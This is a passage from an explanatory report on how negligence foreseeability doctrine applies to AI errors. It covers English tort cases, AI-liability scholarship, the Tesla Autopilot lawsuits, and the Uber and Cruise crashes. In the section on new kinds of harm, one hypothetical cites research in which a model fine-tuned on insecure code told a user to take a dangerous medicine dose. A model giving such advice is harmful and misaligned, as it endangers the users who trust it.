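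The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. In October 1951, the ship's crew carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where workmen were welding. The works manager stopped the welding, made inquiries, and concluded that it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the blaze badly damaged the wharf.

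The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but the Privy Council held that causing one kind of damage doesn't make a defendant liable for another kind that no reasonable person would have foreseen. The operators therefore weren't liable in negligence for the fire. The owners of damaged ships brought a second case about the same fire. In 1966 the Privy Council decided that the ship's engineer should have recognized a small risk of fire, and the operators lost. The outcomes differed because the two cases had different evidence about what a competent engineer would have known.

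The House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows that a defendant can be liable even when much about an accident was unforeseeable. Post Office workmen went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, some of the paraffin turned to vapor, and the flame set off an explosion that shot about 30 feet into the air. The younger boy was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected a lamp to cause such an explosion.

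The Scottish courts had rejected the boy's claim because the explosion was unforeseeable. One judge called it a different kind of event from anything the workmen might have anticipated. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision because the workmen should have foreseen that a child playing with the lamps might burn himself, as the boy did. Lord Reid said that "a known source of danger" had caused the accident in an unforeseeable way, which was no defense. It also didn't matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion too fine. It would have denied damages to a boy whose lamp exploded in his face but allowed them if the lamp had set his clothes alight.

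Later in 1963, the Court of Appeal decided a similar case the other way. In *Doughty v Turner*, a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a cauldron of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted because of a chemical reaction that nobody in the industry knew about, and burned a man standing nearby. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

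This is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since hot liquid burns people whether it splashes or erupts. One possible distinction is why the conduct in each case was careless. Knocking the cover in was careless, if at all, only because it might cause a splash, and that danger had passed without hurting anybody. The workmen in Edinburgh were careless because a child might burn himself on a lamp, which remained a danger throughout.

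The House of Lords took the broader approach again in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on the grass beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them, leaving him paraplegic. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable accident was a child falling through the planks. The House of Lords held that the council should have expected children to meddle with the boat and hurt themselves somehow. Lord Hoffmann added that the council had admitted it should have removed the boat because of the smaller danger, and that removing it would have prevented the larger one at no extra cost.

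### One accident, three descriptions

Suppose one of Bob's cars hits a man on a wet night. Engineers later find that the reflection of a green pharmacy sign lay across his legs, and that the detector's confidence fell just below the level needed for braking. The lawyers could describe the accident in at least three ways:

1. A car hit a pedestrian.
2. A detector trained on daytime images missed a pedestrian at night.
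3. The detector misread this reflection on this man.

Bob could easily have foreseen the first two. Nobody could have foreseen the third.

Bob would probably lose this argument under the rule in *The Wagon Mound*, because being struck by a car is the same kind of damage under all three descriptions. The ship's operators were not liable because they had no reason to think the oil could burn on water at all. Bob would have to show that he had no reason to think his detector might miss people, which is implausible given the published crash studies.

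The Scottish judges whom the House of Lords overruled in *Hughes* might well have accepted the third description, since they thought the explosion came from a combination of circumstances too unlikely to guard against. The House of Lords would probably have treated the detector like the lamp, as a known danger that behaved unpredictably. In *Jolley*, it described the foreseeable accident so broadly that the first description might be enough.

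*Doughty* is Bob's best precedent because he could compare the reflection to the unknown chemical reaction in that case. But everyone knew that darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect, and the reflection was another way darkness could do so. The comparison would suit the reflective strips better, at least until the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its tests in January 2025.

The Restatement's less arbitrary way to choose among the descriptions is to start with the precaution the defendant failed to take. If Bob's fault was that he didn't test at night, the relevant risk is the second description, that the detector would miss people at night. The first is too broad because it would also cover a crash in which a truck pushed Bob's car into the man. Lord Reid allowed for this kind of limit in *Hughes*. If a falling ceiling knocks over a tea urn, the cause of the scalding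 is the ceiling, even if somebody carelessly let children stand near the urn.

A developer has a better chance of avoiding liability where the kind of harm was new. Suppose a company fine-tuned a language model on insecure code in 2024, before Betley and colleagues published their findings. The model told a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, and the user followed its advice. The company had little reason to connect insecure code with bodily injury, so it could rely on *The Wagon Mound*. The user could reply that chatbots were already known to give dangerous advice, whatever their training. The company would have a much weaker defense if it did the same today.

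These older cases did not involve software, so all of this is prediction. American juries have only begun to hear driver-assistance cases, including *Benavides v. Tesla*. The narrow description does the most damage to an injured person's case at the duty stage, where a judge who examines the particular injury can dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

### A foreseeable harm does not prove a breach

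In *Hughes*, the workmen were plainly at fault for leaving the manhole unattended. The crew of the Wagon Mound carelessly spilled the oil, and the council in *Jolley* admitted that it should have removed the boat. The general-type-of-harm rule determined how far these defendants were liable for their carelessness, not whether they had been careless.

Lord Reid discussed an earlier case that shows the difference, *Muir v Glasgow Corporation* (1943). The manageress of a public building let visitors carry an urn of tea through it while children were standing nearby. One of the men let it slip, and the tea scalded the children. Anyone knows that hot tea scalds, but the House of Lords held that she was not negligent because she had no reason to expect the men to drop it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Porter said more generally that a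 remote possibility of injury is not enough. There must be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it", a passage Lord Jenkins later quoted in *Hughes*.

Injury was nearly certain across a whole fleet using Alice's detector, but that alone does not prove a breach. If it did, she would be liable for every pedestrian the detector missed, however carefully she had worked. The woman in reflective strips has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and Alice did not. American courts often compare the cost of the precaution with the probability and size of the harm, a test known as the Hand formula. Alice's published miss rate would prove that she knew of the danger, but it would also help to show that she had taken it seriously.

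Bob's victim can easily name a precaution, such as testing the detector at night and delaying the sale if it did badly, but must also prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm. If Bob's car had hit the woman in reflective strips, he could argue that tests like Alice's would not have saved her. The particular failure therefore matters to causation, even though Bob could not use it to show that the harm was unforeseeable. The woman's best answer to his causation argument might be that the detector was so poor at night that a careful developer would not have sold it.

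### Should AI errors have their own rule?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the ordinary negligence rules are adequate for AI. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is among the more pessimistic papers. It is mainly about people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as doctors and financial advisers. They buy these tools to find patterns that people can't see, so they often can't tell whether a tool's output is an insight or a mistake.

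Suppose a radiologist knows that her software misreads 3 percent of scans. She can foresee that errors will happen, but that doesn't help a patient unless she can tell which scans are affected. Selbst points out that no theory of negligence makes someone liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. He fears that as errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", injured people will regularly lose their claims. Describing the risk more broadly would not help, because the problem he identifies is that the user has no useful precaution to take. He suggests that legislation may have to require AI that people can interpret and inspect.

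Selbst's argument is much weaker when applied to developers, who can test the software, widen the training data and restrict where customers use it. It also doesn't excuse a hospital that buys software without checking how well it works on the hospital's scanners. Selbst treats autonomous driving as a special case, because people can oversee it reliably.

Other scholars think the existing rules need only a generous reading. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil proposes that, at the proximate cause stage, developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unforeseeable. Maarten Herbosch similarly argues that liability can follow if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. He would refine negligence law for AI rather than replace it. Both positions are close to what the House of Lords decided in *Hughes*,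 so adopting them would require less change from English courts than from American judges who examine each injury separately.

Abungu argues that this doesn't explain why courts should widen liability rather than narrow it if AI is truly unpredictable. He answers that developers make their systems unpredictable by choosing accurate and efficient designs over ones that are easier to interpret and predict, and by choosing to let the systems act without supervision. He calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it unfair for developers to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

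He would therefore relax the test for duty when highly autonomous AI agents cause personal injury. Judges would treat injuries from malfunction, misuse or misalignment as foreseeable, without examining how the particular accident happened. Juries would still consider the details under breach and proximate cause. States whose rules already favor injured people would keep those rules. In one of Abungu's examples, an agent turns on a stove while its owner sleeps. A resulting injury would count as foreseeable for the purpose of duty even if nobody could explain why the agent turned on the stove.

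The proposal is modest, since it mainly ensures that a jury hears the case, but the argument behind it doesn't cover every OOD failure. A detector trained only on daytime data would fail at night even if its workings were perfectly transparent, because the fault lies in the training data. Changes in the world also cause some unpredictability that no design would remove. Abungu's reasoning is most persuasive where the developer rejected a more predictable design to get better performance.

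*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is more critical of existing doctrine. It argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, while the traditional categories of tort law rely on foreseeability. It calls this mismatch a "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure. Developers would have to record the provenance of their workflows so that investigators could trace what went wrong.

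Such records would probably be decisive for Bob's detector, because they would show that he had no night images. They would help less with underspecified models, such as the copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds. If one copy fails where another would have succeeded, the immediate reason may be its random seed, and nobody was at fault for choosing it. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have run the stress tests.

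Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor (2025) would focus less on the individual error and more on AI hazards, which they describe as conditions that arise from what a system can do, where people use it and how organizations manage it. Different companies in the supply chain can foresee different parts of the danger. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the developer of a network could have known which hospitals supplied its training data, while a hospital that bought it would know more about its own scanners and patients. Each could take different precautions, even if neither could predict which X-ray the network would misread. This approach makes it easier to identify what each should have done, but it may also encourage them to blame each other.

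### The UK Legal Statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published a Legal Statement on how English private law applies to unintended harm caused by AI. The statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one may influence courts too.

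The Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes her patients the same duty of care whether or not she uses software to read their scans. The company that made the software would also owe them a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The company does not need to know which scans the software will misread.

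The Taskforce is more lenient toward companies that develop general-purpose models. It considers them unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because customers can use such models in an enormous number of ways. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the January draft, indicates that the second category concerns testing by someone further down the supply chain, such as a company that builds a medical app on the model, rather than by the developer.

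This exception concerns unforeseeable uses, not unforeseeable errors. A developer that advertises its model for medical advice could hardly call that use unforeseeable, even if nobody foresaw the particular wrong answer. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI that acts autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

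Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) recounts an example from the January draft that is close to an OOD failure. A company skips real-world testing of a factory robot, which then fails to recognize a wheelchair user and injures him. According to the draft, the company would likely be negligent. It could be negligent without foreseeing the particular accident, because a reasonable company would have tested the robot around the people it was likely to meet.

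The Taskforce also recognizes that an injured person may struggle to prove what caused an AI system's decision. A&O Shearman reports that courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep relevant records. For some injuries where science could not establish the cause, English courts have accepted proof that the defendant materially increased the risk. They have not extended that exception beyond personal injury, and it is uncertain whether they would apply it to a misread image. The Taskforce is least sure about highly autonomous agents, and accepts that courts may find it hard to hold their providers liable without developing the existing rules.

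## What have the Tesla Autopilot crashes and lawsuits decided about foreseeability?

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and maintains a set speed or following distance, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Fatal crashes involving Autopilot have led to some of the first American lawsuits about what a carmaker should have foreseen when its driver-assistance software fails. Two of the crashes were so similar that the second driver's family could argue that the first crash had given Tesla notice. But the best-known verdict, for $243 million, concerns a third crash, in which the car detected the obstacles and didn't brake.

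### Two crashes into crossing trailers

In May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing him. Tesla said that neither Brown nor Autopilot had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign so that the car wouldn't brake for signs.

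The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. The board blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and on Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation.

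The crash gave Tesla notice that its cars might not brake for a crossing vehicle, and that drivers would trust Autopilot on roads where vehicles cross. The board advised carmakers to limit such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers' attention better. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued in a later lawsuit, six carmakers received this advice and Tesla did not respond. In September 2016, Musk said that improved radar braking would work even if the cameras didn't recognize the object ahead, and gave "a truck crossing the road" as one example.

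In March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot in his Model 3 on a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. About ten seconds later, the car went under a trailer crossing the road, and Banner died. The NTSB found that the car's vision system had not consistently tracked the truck. Tesla told the board that it had not designed the collision warning or emergency braking for crossing traffic at highway speeds. Banner's car had newer cameras and software than Brown's, so the problem was not limited to the 2016 system.

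The engineers had not designed the automatic braking to handle a vehicle standing broadside across the lane, so they could have expected it to fail there. They could have expected this even though nobody could have predicted the white trailer against that particular sky.

Banner's widow sued Tesla, and in 2023 a Florida trial judge allowed her to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The judge pointed to the similarity between the two crashes. A state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. It held that the record did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". It also refused to punish Tesla for not providing technology that "it did not advertise and that did not exist".

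This standard is much stricter than the one for negligence. The appeals court decided that the evidence did not justify punishment, without deciding whether a second crash of the same type was foreseeable.

### The crash at Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after Banner's death, George McGee was driving his Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. People often walk and vehicles often stop beside this two-lane rural road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts that he was calling an airline to book a flight when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring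 Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot's cruise control wouldn't exceed 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. The display had shown him an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. The car kept steering itself. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also turned off the emergency braking.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 62 mph and was about 150 feet from the Tahoe. McGee admitted that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

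The case is therefore a poor test of whether a carmaker must foresee perception errors. Unlike Bob's detector, which missed the man in the dark coat, McGee's car registered the main obstacles but failed to act on them. Tesla said this was because it had designed the warning and braking systems for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. A similar limit was behind the two trailer crashes, but the plaintiffs based most of their case on how drivers behave when they use Autopilot.

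### What the judge left to the jury

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims that Benavides's estate and Angulo made against Tesla in June 2025. A manufacturing defect claim requires evidence that the particular car departed from its intended design. The plaintiffs had none, though they suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might one day count as such a defect. Their negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside a road, had not relied on anything Tesla told its customers.

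The claims for defective design and failure to warn survived. Both come from product liability law, so the plaintiffs didn't have to prove negligence. Foreseeability still mattered because Florida courts judge a design by whether it meets consumers' expectations in intended or reasonably foreseeable uses, or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

The plaintiffs' experts objected that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain (the roads and conditions it was designed for) and that it did too little to keep them attentive. They also said it should have warned McGee or braked once it had detected the obstacles.

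The plaintiffs had unusually specific evidence about the driver's inattention. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and switched itself off, but the driver could restore it by stopping, shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. One was on the day of the crash, and he was one warning chime away from another. Tesla therefore had data showing that McGee misused the system, even if nobody at the company had looked.

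Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded some points in its favor. They agreed that drivers get distracted without Autopilot and that other people run the same stop sign without it. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. One expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that she could only speculate whether he would have used his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

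Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that there was enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. To decide a request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, a judge views the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the request and asks whether a reasonable jury could agree with that side. Bloom therefore did not find that Tesla had caused the crash.

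The failure-to-warn claim depended on how to describe the danger, just as *Hughes* depended on how to describe the explosion. A manufacturer in Florida doesn't have to warn of obvious dangers. Tesla described the danger as driving without paying attention, which every licensed driver knows about. Bloom asked whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and thought that reasonable people could disagree. Unlike Bob, who would want a narrow description of his accident, Tesla wanted a broad one, because a danger that everyone can foresee needs no warning.

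McGee's testimony supported both sides. He knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for driving it safely, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 percent, believed the car could drive itself.

Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Bloom regarded these as instructions rather than warnings because they didn't mention injury or death. The owner's manual warned of both, but McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat the claim. The plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to access because Tesla provided it only in electronic form, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

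Finally, she allowed the plaintiffs to ask for punitive damages, for which Florida requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence. She relied on the NTSB's advice after Williston, Tesla's public statements about Autopilot, and evidence that Tesla could have restricted where the system worked. The plaintiffs said General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system this way. The appeals court in Banner's case had refused punitive damages four months earlier, but Bloom noted that it had ruled at an earlier stage of that lawsuit and apparently without such evidence.

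### The verdict

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the losses from Benavides's death at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of those amounts was about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026), a trade site often critical of the company.

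According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense's point of view, Bloom let the jurors hear about only a few other crashes, which closely resembled McGee's, and excluded a long list of others as unfairly prejudicial. The firm thinks the marketing evidence contributed most to the punitive award. That is plausible, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, points out that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. We therefore can't tell from the award whether the jurors were punishing the advertising, the design or Tesla's response to earlier warnings.

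Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee deserved all the blame and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### The appeal

Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is No. 26-10858. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, sets out the argument against liability. In the Chamber's account, the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features:

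- limits on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- cameras to check that they were paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

The Chamber argues that none of these was customary in 2019, and Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. Braking for hazards outside the lane might also make a car stop for things that aren't there and get hit from behind. The Chamber adds that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness.

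This argument is strongest on braking, where Tesla had told Bloom there was no evidence any other car would have stopped. It is weaker on road limits. If one competitor already had them, they were feasible, even if not customary. A road limit also could have prevented the crash without stopping the car. The plaintiffs argue that McGee would have watched the road if the car had not been steering for him. The weak point in their argument is causation, because he might have reached for the phone anyway.

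In September 2026, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" that will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

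The punitive award may be more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation, relying heavily on the Banner decision, argues that a company that follows industry standards and tries to reduce misuse has not shown the near-criminal disregard for life that Florida requires for punitive damages. If the court allows punitive damages at all, the foundation would cap them at the amount of compensation Tesla owes, about $43 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia would allow at most three times that amount, about $128 million.

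The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). An appeals court could uphold the finding of liability and still reduce or remove the punitive damages.

### The trials Tesla won and the cases it settled

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu claimed her Model S had swerved into a curb while on Autopilot. Tesla said she had used the system on a city street despite its warnings, and the jury sided with the company. The second trial was the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The plaintiffs claimed the car had suddenly veered off a highway. The driver had been drinking, and according to Marquette University Law School, the jury had no trouble clearing Tesla.

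Both plaintiffs blamed how the car had steered, which is closer to an OOD failure than anything in the Benavides case. But the juries rejected their claims against Tesla without deciding whether such a failure would have been foreseeable.

Another case might have produced such a decision. In 2018, Walter Huang's car hit a concrete highway barrier in California while he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered toward the barrier because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted because he was distracted and relied on Autopilot too much. Tesla settled with his family just before trial for an undisclosed sum. Fortune (2025) reports that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in settlement or dismissal, so juries have rarely considered them.

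The Benavides case also differed because the driver was not the one suing. A driver who sues has usually seen the on-screen warnings and agreed to supervise the car. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to this, and Tesla could not say that they had misused its product. Tesla could still blame McGee, the driver, and the jury accepted that he was mainly at fault, but this only reduced Tesla's share of the compensation.

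### The investigation into reduced visibility

In October 2024, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance software, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond properly.

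By July 2026, NHTSA had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek. In an engineering analysis, the agency gathers the evidence it needs to decide whether to seek a recall. The upgrade is not a finding that the software is defective.

Anyone could list glare and fog as dangerous conditions before a car goes on sale, so Tesla would struggle to call them unforeseeable. The cause of the errors is harder to establish, because fog, like darkness, can make images less informative as well as less like the training data.

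### What the courts have decided

On foreseeability, Bloom's ruling establishes only that a carmaker can't avoid a trial just by showing that the driver was careless, if a jury could find that the design made such carelessness more likely. Tesla had little reason to deny that distracted drivers are foreseeable, since it warned against inattention in its own manual. The dispute was over whether Tesla or the driver had to guard against that danger, and the jury found that both did.

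That answer binds only the parties to the case, and other judges can disagree with Bloom's reasoning. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight in the federal courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama. But the court would be interpreting Florida's product liability law, which the Florida Supreme Court could later interpret differently.

Courts have not settled whether an earlier crash gives enough notice to justify punitive damages. The state appeals court found that it did not, based on the record in Banner's case, but Bloom had a fuller record and found that it did. The two decisions may be compatible, but Tesla's supporters deny that the facts differ in any way that matters.

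None of these cases has decided when a carmaker should foresee that its software will misread a scene. Banner's case came closest, because his widow could point to an earlier crash with the same type of obstacle and the same result. A plaintiff with a less similar precedent would have to persuade a court to define the class of failure more broadly, such as "large objects that the system does not recognize". Tesla could reply that it had worked on the specific problem the Williston crash revealed, and that the new failure was different.

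## What do the failures of driverless cars show about foreseeing rare situations?

In the Tesla lawsuits, the company could blame a driver who should have been watching the road. The developer of a driverless car has no such driver to blame, so it has to plan for whatever the car may meet. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi (driverless taxi) from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. In April 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, drove into floodwater in San Antonio. These situations were not equally hard to foresee, though a company could call any of them rare.

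### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo driven by Uber's experimental automated system was approaching at 44 mph, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system detected, first by radar and then by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

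| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
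| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its classification and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. As a result, it treated Herzberg as a series of new objects, even though she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

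When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake right away. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay whenever a hazard called for hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

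The delay probably mattered less than the discarded positions. The car was about 73 feet away when the delay began, and Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. By a rough calculation, braking immediately and as hard as those limits allowed would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

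Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber had good reason to foresee the event. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators, whom it trained to expect jaywalkers, had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's best defense was that it relied on the operator to handle this danger, but she was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to guard against operators losing attention. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than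 five months before the crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Neither change required a scientific discovery. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so this doesn't show how well the software would handle other surprises.

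The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Porter, Ryan and colleagues expect the human closest to an accident to become the scapegoat. Vasquez was in that position, though she was plainly careless.

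### San Francisco: a collision the car misread

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light changed, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

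*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a timeline from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. While a woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The car then predicted that her path and that of a Nissan could intersect, but its software did not account for a collision between them. It lost continuous track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her.

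The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. Instead, the car sped up slightly and sent the command to brake about half a second later. It was still traveling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred. The woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar, and the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. The car stopped for a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over, before Cruise's remote staff had connected. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not detected a wheel slipping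 and stopped.

Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". FOX Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to accidents that others start. He points out that the woman could also have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the robotaxi's lane.

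Cruise's defense is more persuasive for the first impact than for the dragging. Few engineers would have listed this chain of events in advance, and many human drivers might also have hit her. But preventing the dragging required foreseeing something much less specific, that a person may be under the car after a collision. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

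Once Cruise looked into the problem, it could also estimate how rare it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the crash a "singular incident" and estimates that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If Cruise's 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise made its estimate in a little over three weeks, using past driving data and simulations. It could presumably have done similar work before the crash if someone had thought to ask how rare the problem was.

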